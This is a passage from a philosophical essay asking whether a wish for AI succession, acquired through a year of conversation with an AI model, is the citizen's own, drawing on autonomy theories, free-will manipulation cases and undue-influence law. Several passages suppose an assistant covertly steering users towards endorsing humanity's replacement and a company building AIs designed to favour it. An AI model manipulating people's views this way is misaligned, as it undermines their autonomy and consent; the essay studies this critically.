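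Worsnip's account also addresses two of White's doubts. White pointed out that he would not believe Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, and that this does not threaten the belief. Worsnip agrees, because studying philosophy is not a sign of irrational thinking. White also thought that disagreement should trouble us no more when opinions follow people's backgrounds or interests than when they are scattered at random. Worsnip thinks it often should, since such a pattern suggests bias on both sides.

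### Which explanations people find debunking

Many people will feel that evolution is a respectable source for a belief and a chatbot is not. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five online experiments with American adults that may help explain why (*When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*).

In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a region of his brain was active when he expressed a belief, such as that there is a God or that killing an innocent person is wrong. Some read that activity in this region usually goes with true beliefs, some that it usually goes with false ones, and some only that it goes with beliefs on that subject. They then rated how Michael's confidence ought to change, on a scale from -3 to 3. The averages were 1.36 for the region linked to truth and -0.40 for the one linked to falsehood. People thought the neutral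 information should also make Michael more confident, by 0.83, although it should have made no difference. Moral beliefs were an exception, because participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in them even when the region was linked to falsehood.

The researchers suspected that people had taken the neutral description to mean that Michael's brain was working normally. In a second experiment, with 107 people, they described the brain activity as either normal or abnormal, and said it had no connection with whether the belief was true. Participants still thought normal activity should raise Michael's confidence, by 0.75 on average, while abnormal activity made no reliable difference. In a third experiment, with 258 people, they found a similar pattern for explanations from genetics and psychology.

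"Normal" can mean common or working as it should, so the fourth experiment varied the two separately. The 196 participants read about a pattern of brain activity found more often in believers in God. They read that the pattern was either common or rare, and that it showed a brain system either "doing what it evolved to do" or malfunctioning. Whether the pattern was common made no difference. People thought Michael should become more confident in God's existence if the system was doing what it evolved to do (0.39) and less confident if it was malfunctioning (-0.45).

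In the last experiment, 539 people judged a supposed discovery about the brains of believers or atheists, for instance by saying whether they accepted it and whether schools should teach it. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery traced atheism to an abnormality rather than to normal functioning, and when it traced belief in God to normal functioning rather than to an abnormality. Theists showed no reliable difference. So people may more readily accept an unflattering explanation of a view they reject than of a view they hold.

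These effects were mostly modest. The researchers excluded about half the people recruited for the third and fourth experiments, largely for failing comprehension checks, though the main results held when they included everyone who had finished. None of the experiments involved an AI or asked about an evolutionary explanation like Street's. Still, they suggest why the citizen's retort can seem unconvincing even to people who can't say what is wrong with it. People may hear "evolution gave you that belief" as reassurance that their minds are working properly, and "a chatbot gave you that belief" as a sign that something has gone wrong.

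Plunkett and colleagues note that philosophers and biologists often reject the assumption that natural selection favours true beliefs. A lung, for example, does what it evolved to do without producing any beliefs. The neighbour therefore can't rely on the feeling that evolved beliefs are sounder, and by Vavova's principle these experiments are a small independent reason to distrust that feeling.

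### Believing now what one expects to believe later

A defender of succession asked why people who expect wise and compassionate AIs to persuade them one day, and rightly, should not agree already. Sometimes it makes sense to adopt a belief early. If a doctor who has seen a woman's medical test results tells her that she will believe she is healthy once she reads the report this evening, she would be foolish to keep worrying until then.

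A couple who have accepted a free weekend from a timeshare company are in a different position. Their friends have warned them that almost everybody comes home convinced that the flat is a bargain. They now have good reason to expect that they will believe this too by Sunday, and so to leave their bank card at home. The woman would not have believed she was healthy if the test had shown otherwise, but the salesman would have been just as convincing about a bad flat.

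The invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a citizen thinks succession has a 20% chance of being good. After talking to the AI, the citizen would have a 90% chance of endorsing succession if it is good and an 80% chance if it is not, which makes 82% overall. Learning in advance that they will endorse it should therefore raise the citizen's estimate only from 20% to 22%. A citizen who planned to think the question over alone would have just a 28% chance of endorsing succession, but learning in advance that this would happen should raise the estimate to 43%. Merely *expecting* to be persuaded should change nothing, because an 82% chance of ending up at 22% and an 18% chance of ending up at 11% average out to the original 20%.

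So people should defer to a belief that AI will give them later only if they have reason to think they would not come to hold it if it were false. That reason has to be independent of the belief. Otherwise, they are like the participant who assured herself that she was in the lucky half. The defender of succession avoided this problem by stipulating that people would be persuaded *correctly*. But anyone who knows they would be persuaded correctly already knows that succession would be good, so they don't need to defer to their future belief.

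If the AI's case will consist of arguments, the citizen can ask to hear them today and judge them. If it will consist of decades of experience with AIs that have proved wise and kind, people in the future may well be better judges than we are. But nobody has had that experience yet or knows what people will learn from it. For now, the citizen can believe at most that succession might be good if the AIs turned out that way. Since the referendum would make the transfer permanent, this is a better reason to postpone the vote than to vote yes.

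## Whether a preference that came from outside can be one's own

The rules about evidence apply to the citizen's belief that AI succession would be good, but not to a bare wish for it. The neighbour can still object that the wish isn't really the citizen's own, but needs an account of autonomy to support that objection.

Philosophers who write about autonomy tend to start by granting the citizen's main point. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, says that we all know no one is self-made, and that influences throughout our lives explain our values and preferences. He asks which of these values and preferences still deserve the weight that moral and political theories give to what a person wants.

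On a structural account, a preference is one's own if it fits one's present attitudes in the right way, however it formed. On a historical account, how it formed also matters. Both accounts are usually procedural, meaning that whether a preference is one's own depends on how one acquired or holds it, not on its content.

### Endorsement, whatever the past

The best-known structural account is Harry Frankfurt's, which distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A smoker who hates wanting cigarettes has a first-order desire that conflicts with a second-order one, and in that sense the craving is not her own. A smoker who is happy to want them has no such conflict. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences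 and values.

This test treats the two voters alike. If the citizen reflects on wanting succession and is glad to want it, the wish is the citizen's own, and the same goes for the neighbour's wish to survive. Some people on each side would fail the test. Someone might feel drawn to succession and be ashamed of it, and someone dying in pain might have decided that she has had enough and regard her remaining urge to live as a nuisance. Structuralists avoid special pleading because they don't consider where either wish came from.

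Mele's case of Ann and Beth, which Cyr retells in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, shows a drawback of this view. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He has psychologists work out which values make Ann so productive, then has brainwashers install those values in Beth and remove the ones that compete with them. Neither woman knows this has happened. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

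Beth now approves of her devotion to philosophy as warmly as Ann does, so a structural account implies that the devotion is her own. Most people think something has gone wrong with Beth's motives but not with Ann's. If their present minds are alike in every relevant way, the difference must be in their pasts.

Further reflection wouldn't necessarily help Beth. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, points out that brainwashers could leave her powers of reflection intact and make the new values central to her identity. She would then mostly judge the rest of her life by those values and seldom test them against anything else. Weimer takes Frankfurt to accept that such twins do not differ, at least in free action and responsibility. Someone who accepts this about the referendum has to be equally untroubled if an AI company brainwashes a million people to vote yes or no the night before the vote,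 as long as they wake up pleased with their new opinion.

The structural test may also give the wrong result for people whom nobody has brainwashed. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Frankfurt's test favours the wish to be obedient because it is the higher-order one. Friedman thinks the woman might govern herself better by acting on her reluctance and questioning her ideal of obedience.

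Something similar could happen to the citizen. After a year of conversation with the assistant, the citizen might think it parochial to care about one's own species, but still feel a stab of grief at the thought of the last generation of children and be embarrassed by it. By the structural test, the grief is the foreign element, but the neighbour would say it is the only one of these attitudes that the assistant didn't produce.

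Gerald Dworkin saw part of the problem and added a second requirement, procedural independence. A person's reflection must be free of influences such as hypnosis, subliminal messages and manipulation. He wanted a principled way to tell these from influences that improve reflection, but admitted he had no general account of the difference. The historical accounts are attempts to provide one.

### Whether one would have resisted

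Christman shifted the question from whether a person approves of a desire to whether she would have accepted how it formed. He saw that requiring a person's desires to fit together well would not be enough, since conditioning can produce a perfectly coherent set, even over a whole life. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions before criticising them. Put more simply, a desire is autonomous if:

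1. The person paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The conditions rule out Beth's new values, because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had seen them at work. To test the citizen's wish for succession, we could imagine going back to last spring and pointing out to the citizen what the assistant was doing. If the citizen would have stopped talking to it, the wish fails. If the citizen would have said "Yes, it's giving me arguments, and some of them are good", the wish passes, provided the other two conditions hold.

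Christman's examples of what inhibits self-reflection include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, complains that Christman also mentions manipulation without explaining what counts as it, an omission that matters a great deal for the neighbour.

The first condition also seems to rule out some desires that people are glad to have. A boy who hated his compulsory swimming lessons would have resisted them if he could, yet he may have loved swimming ever since. Christman later asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after reflecting on how it arose, and the swimmer would not. But as Weimer notes, whether someone would feel alienated depends on their present state of mind, so the new test is likely to have trouble with psychological twins. Beth, for example, might well be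 grateful to the dean because of her new values.

Killmister thinks critics dismiss such approval too quickly. A person who is only partly indoctrinated can compare the indoctrinated values with her other values. If she has no other values left, then either the indoctrinated values now make up who she is, or she has a truer self beneath them that no society has touched. Killmister doubts that such a self exists, and concludes that Christman's test is incomplete rather than mistaken.

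Mele objects that Christman's 1991 conditions concern only the past. In his example, which Weimer describes, an addiction specialist named Alice decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin to experience it for herself. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and wants to be rid of the desire, but can't. Because she welcomed its development, the desire counts as autonomous under Christman's conditions, yet she is plainly not governing herself now. Christman's 1993 version added that the person must be minimally rational about the desire at the time in question, without conflicting desires that significantly affect her behaviour.

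Tests based on reflection also face a practical difficulty. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that they seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Killmister repeats an old story from the hypnotist Albert Moll, who told a hypnotised man to wrap a flower pot in a cloth when he woke, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and explained that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. Killmister allows that the story may not be entirely reliable, but people do readily invent explanations of what they do. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, most participants whose opinions had moved denied any influence. The citizen's assurance that "I would not have resisted" is therefore only weak evidence.

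### Whether something bypassed the person's judgement

Mele's own test asks whether an influence went around a person's capacities for controlling her mental life. These include the ability to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with values after informed, critical reflection. Killmister sets out the conditions under which someone is, in Mele's special sense, compelled to have a desire or value:

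1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed those capacities.
2. She is practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has never had other attitudes that would support her endorsing it, except ones that she was also compelled to have.

The third condition excludes cases like that of Odysseus, who had his crew keep him aboard while the ship passed the sirens. The second is stricter than it may sound because, according to Weimer, people are practically unable to shed a value if they can't bring about the conditions in which they would lose it and those conditions won't arise some other way. Mele holds that nobody autonomously possesses a value she is compelled to have, but he doesn't claim that every other value is autonomous.

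Someone who argues with an assistant, checks its claims and gradually changes her mind has used her capacities for judgement, so the first condition doesn't hold. Someone the assistant steered without her noticing may meet the first condition but not the second. In the persuasion experiments with follow-ups, much or most of an AI's effect on people's opinions wore off within months. If an afternoon in the library would change a citizen's mind, she was not compelled to want succession, even if the assistant's methods were underhand. A year of daily steering might produce a preference that is harder to shed, but nobody has tested that.

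The test works less well for ordinary childhoods. Mele treats capacities that a young child hasn't developed yet as bypassed. His example is a child whose parents describe the punishment of doubters in hell so vividly that she can never question her faith. It seems right to say that this upbringing bypassed her capacities. But Killmister notes that many other attitudes we can't shed also go back to early childhood, such as love for our parents or trust in mathematical proof.

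Killmister's example is Julie, a young woman whose much older partner says he would find her more attractive if she had larger breasts. She thinks it over and leaves him, because her parents taught her, long before she could evaluate the idea, that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks, and she could not now believe otherwise. Few people would say that Julie fails to govern herself. Mele's fourth condition ought to count her as self-governing, since as an adult she finds the principle reasonable. But her parents also instilled her respect for reasons before she could reason, and she can't shed that either. On Killmister's reading, her endorsement therefore comes from attitudes she was also compelled to have, and the test wrongly implies that she doesn't govern herself.

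### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn starts from preferences that adapt to what is available. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated these with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster thought that such preferences undermine autonomy, but that someone who knowingly lowers her ambitions to fit her circumstances may be perfectly autonomous. He had trouble explaining the difference. The fox's preference formed unconsciously, but that can't be enough to explain it, because desires for food and sleep also form unconsciously and nobody thinks they make us less autonomous.

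Colburn proposes that the fox's explanation *has* to be unconscious. An influence on a preference is covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. The fox can't go on sincerely thinking the grapes are sour while recognising that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. A fox who said "I can't get the grapes, so I'll learn to like blackberries" would have no such problem.

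Colburn borrows another example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too quickly for anyone to notice, and people leave their seats wanting some. (The story goes back to a marketing researcher who later admitted to faking the evidence.) In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn describes what could happen if someone told a customer about the advertisements. She might lose the desire. She might keep it because she can think of good reasons to eat ice cream, in which case those reasons now explain it. Or she might be unable to shake it and come to resent it as a craving. In each case, the advertisements no longer explain a preference that she sincerely holds.

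He thinks this matters because a person's own account of what she wants usually has some authority. If a man says he practises the harp because playing it well is worthwhile, an observer will normally give the same explanation. But an observer explaining why the fox doesn't want the grapes leaves out the fox's own reason.

The fable fits one route to pro-succession views well. An engineer might become convinced that nobody can stop AI from replacing humanity and, within a few months, find the prospect beautiful. If he can say "It's coming anyway, so I've decided to make my peace with it", nothing about the change is covert. But if he would stop finding it beautiful on realising that he had only been consoling himself, his preference is like the fox's. The neighbour could have the same problem. People may prefer that humans direct the future partly because there has never been another candidate,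 and some might hesitate if they recognised that as their reason.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed by covert influence. If a hidden advertisement leads a customer to buy an ice cream cone and she enjoys it, it is hard to say what harm the advertisement did her. Colburn's later essay offers at least the beginning of an answer. If we respect people's preferences because we think their own perspective should help determine how their lives go, we have reason to worry when that perspective plays no part in explaining what they prefer. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the enjoyment matters.

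### Four preferences compared

The table applies the four tests to two wishes the neighbour might have and two ways the citizen might have come to want succession. "Open argument" means that the citizen knew an AI was making the case and could question it and consult other sources.

| | Endorsed on reflection | No resistance to how it formed | Not compelled | No covert explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
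| Evolved wish not to die | Passes if endorsed | Passes for most people | In doubt | Passes |
| Wish for humanity to continue, learned from one's culture | Passes if endorsed | Passes unless the person would have resisted the teaching | Passes if the person could give it up | Passes unless the teaching had to go unnoticed |
| Wish for succession, reached through open argument with an AI | Passes if endorsed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
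| Wish for succession, produced by hidden steering | Passes if endorsed | Fails if the person would have resisted | Fails if the person also can't shed it | Fails if the steering had to go unnoticed |

The evolved wish to live passes Colburn's test because people can learn why natural selection favoured it and still want to live because of the same underlying cause. But his reason for caring about covert influence might count against some versions of the wish. If the neighbour says "I want to live because life is precious", and a biologist says "You want to live because creatures that didn't have left no descendants", their explanations differ much as the fox's and Aesop's do. The biologist could, however, be explaining why the neighbour finds life precious, in which case the neighbour's reason is still part of the full explanation. Someone who is asked why they want to live and says "I just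 do" has given no explanation for the biologist to contradict.

Hidden steering may not always be covert by Colburn's definition, which requires that the influence depend on people's ignorance of it. In the writing-assistant experiments, telling participants about the assistant's bias didn't protect them from its influence, so that influence apparently didn't depend on their ignorance. However, people who know that an assistant is biased may still not believe that it changed *their* opinion, and we don't know how many would have kept the new opinion if they had believed this.

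None of the three historical tests separates AI from evolution as a source of preferences. They come much closer to separating open influence from secret influence, since an AI that argues openly passes all three and one that steers people secretly may fail them all. A government that secretly steered people towards wanting humanity to survive would fail in the same way. Colburn rejects the idea that a preference isn't one's own if another agent caused it. If a friend lends you a recording of Handel to get you hooked, and it works, there is nothing wrong with your new love of Handel. An addiction that nobody caused could be much less your own. Whether it matters that the influencer stands to gain is a separate question.

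So the neighbour can discount a preference that hidden steering produced without special pleading, because philosophers designed these tests with hypnotists and advertisers in mind, and anyone can apply them to the neighbour's own preferences. But the neighbour then has to find out what the assistant did, and accept the wishes of a citizen whom the assistant persuaded openly.

The column on compulsion is a problem for the neighbour. On Mele's test, a wish that someone reached by arguing with a chatbot has a better claim to be their own than the wish not to die, which developed before they could judge anything and which most people could not give up if they tried. If we accepted that result, the citizen's reply would be stronger than the citizen supposed.

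### Values that nobody chose

We shouldn't take at face value the requirement that a wish have no outside origin, because no one's wishes would meet it. People judge a possible new value by the values they already have. If they must have judged those values too, they must have used still earlier ones, and so on back to infancy, when they had no values to judge by. Structural accounts face a similar regress through higher orders of desire. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire mine, it seems that a third-order desire would have to make the second-order one mine. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. Historical accounts also need a point beyond which a person's earlier values don't have to be the result of judgement.

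Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, understands autonomy as governing one's life by one's values, which are stable aims and policies that a person's self-esteem depends on. He argues that someone who had never lived in a society probably wouldn't have any values. Without shared customs or a tradition of cooperation, people would spend their lives meeting their immediate needs. They would have few examples of what a person might care about, and might not even have the concept of friendship, which they would need in order to value it. So cultural influence normally makes self-government possible rather than threatening it.

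Copp then compares three versions of a story about Mr Lonely, an unhappy man with no religious convictions, who joins a cult and comes to share its values. In one version, the members manipulate him by subtly threatening to withdraw their friendship, which compromises his autonomy. In another, nobody means to pressure him, and neither he nor the members realise how much pressure he is under. His values change without his noticing or deciding anything. Copp thinks he is less than fully autonomous here too, since he could have understood and controlled the change but didn't. In the last version, he sees what is happening and lets it happen because he values friendship and belonging, and his autonomy need not be compromised.

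A lonely citizen could relate to an assistant in any of these ways, but the middle one is especially relevant because it involves no bad intentions. Over a year of pleasant evenings, the citizen might absorb the assistant's outlook without anybody planning it and without considering whether to adopt it. The neighbour would then have a real complaint, though a weaker one than if the assistant had made its friendship conditional on agreement.

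Copp thinks that raising a child is different, because there isn't yet an autonomous agent whose control the influence could undermine. He imagines engineers who build a robot and implant values in it before switching it on. They haven't manipulated anyone, since the robot wasn't yet an agent, and it might still be autonomous if it then governs its life by those values. In the same way, evolution and upbringing helped create the neighbour, whereas the assistant changed a citizen who already had values. That gives the neighbour a principled reason to treat the two kinds of influence differently, and it also protects Julie.

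But Copp's view would also protect some alarming upbringings. If a company raised children from birth to long for their replacement by machines, the usual objection to manipulation would not apply. Copp does say that autonomous agents must be able to reconsider and change their values, which would rule out an upbringing like that of the child who can't question her faith for fear of hell. It wouldn't rule out one that taught children to favour succession but left them able to change their minds. If we find that disturbing, perhaps it is because of what the company is teaching or what it has done to the children, rather than because their wishes are not their own.

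Cyr doubts that where a person's values came from can make an all-or-nothing difference to moral responsibility, even for adults, and the argument carries over to autonomy fairly easily. When people first become responsible for their actions, they act from characters they had no control over. If they can be responsible anyway, and Beth is not relevantly different, then she can be responsible for reviewing the manuscript. Copp would presumably reply that Beth is different because the brainwashers overrode an agent who already existed.

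Cyr does think that history affects the *degree* of responsibility. Beth is less responsible than Ann because she had less control over the values she is acting on. Similarly, people often blame a film's villain somewhat less, without excusing him, when they learn about his terrible childhood. Control can also grow, as when a young person reflects on values she never chose, keeps some and revises others, and so gradually becomes more responsible for what she does. Beth could do the same with her new values if she had the time.

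If we apply this to the referendum, most people's wishes start out as a matter of luck and become more their own as they think about them. A neighbour who has wondered for decades whether humanity deserves to continue may therefore have made their wish more their own than a citizen who has thought about succession for a few months. But a neighbour who has never thought about it wishes to survive only because of evolution, and can take no credit for that. A citizen who has spent the year testing the assistant's arguments might have made the wish for succession more fully their own than this neighbour has made the wish to survive.

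### Whether it matters what the preference is for

Someone could object that these tests ignore the most striking thing about the citizen's wish, which is that it is for humanity's replacement. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, criticises theories that place no limits on what an autonomous person may choose and don't require the ability to recognise genuine reasons. Knutzen argues that these theories arbitrarily treat a grasp of facts, but not of values, as important to autonomy. Such a theory might count the citizen as less autonomous for not knowing whether the AIs would be conscious, but not for failing to see why this mattered. Knutzen also thinks that such theories have trouble explaining why we hold autonomous people responsible for their choices and why we should respect those choices.

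One way to judge whether a preference is someone's own is to look at its content. Killmister discusses Natalie Stoljar's argument that women who believe motherhood makes them worthier have absorbed a false norm, and that choices based on it are not autonomous. The neighbour might similarly say that a person who thinks of humanity as a mere bootloader for AI has absorbed a false and demeaning idea of human worth. Killmister objects that Stoljar doesn't explain *how* a false norm stops someone from governing herself, because Stoljar's theory comes close to defining autonomy as the absence of an oppressive upbringing and so can't explain why such an upbringing undermines it.

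Another problem is that each side in a dispute about succession thinks the other's norm is false. The citizen could answer that loyalty to one's own species is a prejudice, as Larry Page reportedly told Elon Musk, and that the neighbour's wish is therefore not autonomous. To use the test against the citizen alone, the neighbour would first have to show that humanity ought to survive. If the neighbour could show that, it would be a better reason to vote no than the origin of the citizen's wish.

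The theories that Knutzen favours are less partisan, because they require the capacity to recognise and respond to reasons but leave open what a person with that capacity will choose. An assistant that left the citizen unable to take an objection seriously would have damaged the citizen's autonomy, even if it had done so openly. Natural selection may have done some of the same damage, since it is hard to reason people out of the fear of death, although they do sometimes give their lives for others. The two voters disagree about which reasons are good, but there are some that both should accept. We could ask the citizen whether they would still want succession if they learned that the machines feel nothing, and ask the neighbour whether humanity should continue if nearly everyone's life were going to be unbearable. A voter who couldn't see why either question mattered would have a poor claim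 to have thought the vote through, whoever first suggested the choice.

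## Influence by a party that gains from the consent

The tests of autonomy leave out whether the source of an influence gains from it, which is probably what struck the neighbour first. Natural selection has no aims and gains nothing when a person wants to live, but the company that designed the assistant may have hoped for a yes vote and stood to profit from one. If this difference matters, the neighbour can discount the citizen's wish but not the wish to survive. This would not be special pleading, because the same rule would apply to anyone's assistant and anyone's vote.

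Philosophers have examined the difference mostly in debates about free will and determinism. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists hold that people could be free and morally responsible in a deterministic world. Incompatibilists deny this, and some support their view with cases in which one person manipulates another.

### From a pressed button to an ordinary life

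De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, survey these arguments. One of the most widely discussed is Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, about a Professor Plum who decides to kill someone named White. Plum makes the same decision each time, and only the background changes:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he thinks over his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
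2. Neuroscientists programme Plum at the beginning of his life so that he will one day reason this way.
3. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquires the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world where nobody manipulates him.

Even when the scientists press the button, Plum meets the conditions that many compatibilists set for responsibility. For example, he can respond to reasons, and he approves of the desire he acts on. Still, he doesn't seem responsible. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is relevant to responsibility, so Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

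The citizen could use this list. The neighbour would surely discount a yes vote if a company had pressed a button in the citizen's head on the morning of the referendum, and presumably also if the company had programmed the citizen at birth. But it is then hard to say why a society that brings people up to favour succession is any different. The neighbour is at the bottom of the list, with a wish to survive that came from natural selection and an ordinary childhood. If there is no relevant difference between these cases, the neighbour cannot discount the citizen's wish for succession without also discounting their own wish to survive.

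Pereboom's argument is about whether people are responsible for what they do, not whether their wishes are their own. But John Martin Fischer, a compatibilist, has suggested that our reactions to manipulated people are responses to their loss of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. If he is right, such cases bear more on whether the voters' wishes in the referendum are their own than on whether the murderer is responsible.

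### A person made to order

Mele's zygote argument replaces the neuroscientists with a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of the universe and its deterministic laws, so she can work out which zygote (fertilised egg) would develop into a person who will bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman, and thirty years later the resulting person, Ernie, does what Diana planned. Many people judge that he isn't responsible for it. If they are right, and if the way his zygote was created makes no relevant difference, then in a deterministic world people conceived in the usual way aren't responsible for what they do either.

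Ernie is a harder case than Beth, whose brainwashers bypassed her capacities for judgement. Ernie had no such capacities when Diana made him, and nobody has bypassed the ones he developed later. The only thing that might set his motives apart from other people's is that somebody planned them.

It isn't clear how far we can rely on our reactions to Ernie. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova argues that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support Mele's argument. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd instead asks why Diana isn't nervous about how Ernie will use his free will, if she really gave it to him.

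### Whether the manipulator makes the difference

Compatibilists have two main replies. Those who take a soft line agree that the manipulated person isn't responsible, but say that ordinary people differ from him in some relevant way. Those who take a hard line say that he is responsible.

The neighbour needs a soft-line reply that treats the manipulator as the relevant difference. De Marco and Cyr (2024) identify a family of such views in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. These views hold that being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. On such a view, Diana's plan could spoil Ernie's motives even though natural selection doesn't spoil anyone's.

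But our reactions often stay the same when the manipulator is removed from the example. In the survey, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind woman who sleeps through an electromagnetic storm and wakes with the values of a killer. She thinks it over, finds that murdering her neighbor fits her new values, and does it. If she isn't responsible, the reason can't be that somebody controlled her. Likewise, if a storm had left the citizen longing for humanity to be replaced, people would recommend medical help before a vote, even though no company had planned the change.

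Philosophers still disagree about cases like Natalie's. Xiaofei Liu thinks these cases favour views that focus on the manipulator. De Marco replies in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that people who explain the cases by saying that Natalie's judgement was bypassed have no reason to change their view.

Fischer thinks Plum's responsibility depends on when the scientists interfere. Plum isn't responsible when they press the button, but can be if they only programmed him at the start of his life. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that John and Mary conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. He finds their intentions completely irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, replies that Plum's reasoning is about as much his own in the button case as in the programming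 case, which should push Fischer towards the hard line. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, defends a soft line on the button case. He argues that the scientists' intervention becomes part of the process leading to the killing, so Plum isn't exercising intentional agency at all.

Michael McKenna takes the hard line, though he admits in *Resisting the manipulation argument* (2014) that this means resisting an attractive intuition. As in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), he reads Pereboom's list from the bottom up. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided. If no step on the list makes a relevant difference, that person should also be undecided about the Plum with the button. McKenna supports this with examples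 of real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts say they have. He thinks our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and become unreliable in very different settings.

The hard-line reply does not help the neighbour. If Plum can be responsible despite the button, the citizen's wish can be the citizen's own despite the assistant. Pereboom and McKenna disagree about whether to discount anybody's wish, but both would treat the two voters alike. Only a soft-line reply treats the voters differently, and the soft-line replies that can explain Natalie's case consider how a change happened, not whether anyone planned it. So an open argument from an assistant whose makers hoped for a yes vote leaves the wish as much the voter's own as the same argument in a library book would.

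### A voter designed to favour succession

Suppose a company with Diana's powers creates a zygote that will grow into Vera, who at thirty will think carefully and vote for AI succession. Another woman, conceived in the ordinary way, happens to have the same genes and the same sort of life, and votes yes for the same reasons. It is hard to find anything that makes Vera's wish less her own than her double's. Mickelson thinks Ernie's problem is constitutive luck, because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires. But that is equally true of Vera, her double and the neighbour.

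The company would still be in an awkward position if it cited Vera's ballot as her permission to replace her. Todd describes a similar problem with blame, in which God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill a man named Jones for selfish reasons. It seems absurd for God then to blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy, but some critics reply that God's involvement in the killing is enough to explain it. If the critics are right, a designer can lack the standing to hold people to what they did even when those people are fully responsible for it. In the same way, a company that built Vera to agree would be badly placed to answer her complaints with "But you agreed", though someone who had no part in her design might be better placed to say it.

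The designed mind might also be an AI. A company could train a system from the outset to favour succession. By Copp's reasoning about the robot with built-in values, this training would not manipulate anyone, because there would be no earlier agent to manipulate. If the system had preferences at all, they might be its own. But if such systems could vote, the company could make ten million of them overnight, and the result would be a swindle even if their votes were sincere. They also couldn't consent for the rest of us, just as the citizen can't consent for the neighbour.

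No real company has Diana's foresight. A year with an assistant can at most make a yes vote more likely.

### Consent is given to someone

Unlike a wish, which need not involve anyone else, consent releases another party from a duty, so its validity may depend on how that party behaved. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a visitor who admires an ornament and accepts it as a gift. The visitor does nothing wrong unless the owner offered it under a threat of violence.

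Pettigrew's harder example is an owner who gives the ornament away because her family used to punish her for seeking anything for herself. Her generosity is now genuine, but he thinks it would still be somewhat wrong for the visitor to take the gift. He thinks this is because the pressure left her so little room to make up her own mind, not because something outside her influenced her preferences.

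He contrasts this with Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties. Raising the child means paying close attention to it, and Holt comes to value being a parent. Pettigrew thinks Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective, although the change began with unjust pressure. By this standard, an assistant that turned the citizen's attention to succession has done little harm if the citizen could still think in other ways. Pettigrew discusses only unjust social pressure and leaves other kinds open, so his account doesn't cover natural selection, though it might cover a culture that punished people for doubting whether humanity should go on.

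The neighbour could propose a beneficiary test, under which a party that gains from someone's consent and helped to produce it must be able to show that it acted fairly. Natural selection can't fail this test, because it isn't a party that can gain from people's desire to live or owe them honesty. English judges have applied a similar test for two centuries, so the neighbour would not be inventing it for this argument.

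### Undue influence

The leading modern statement of the law of undue influence is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. *Undue Influence* (Hill 2025), updated after the Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025, still lists it among the most prominent cases. The House of Lords heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said that he had used undue influence to make her sign.

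Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, quoted a judge who in 1807 had asked "how the intention was produced". Influence is undue if it produces consent that "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". This can happen through threats or other overt pressure, but also without them, when someone takes unfair advantage of a person who trusts or depends on him.

The person who complains of undue influence normally has to prove it. But a court will usually presume it if she can show two things:

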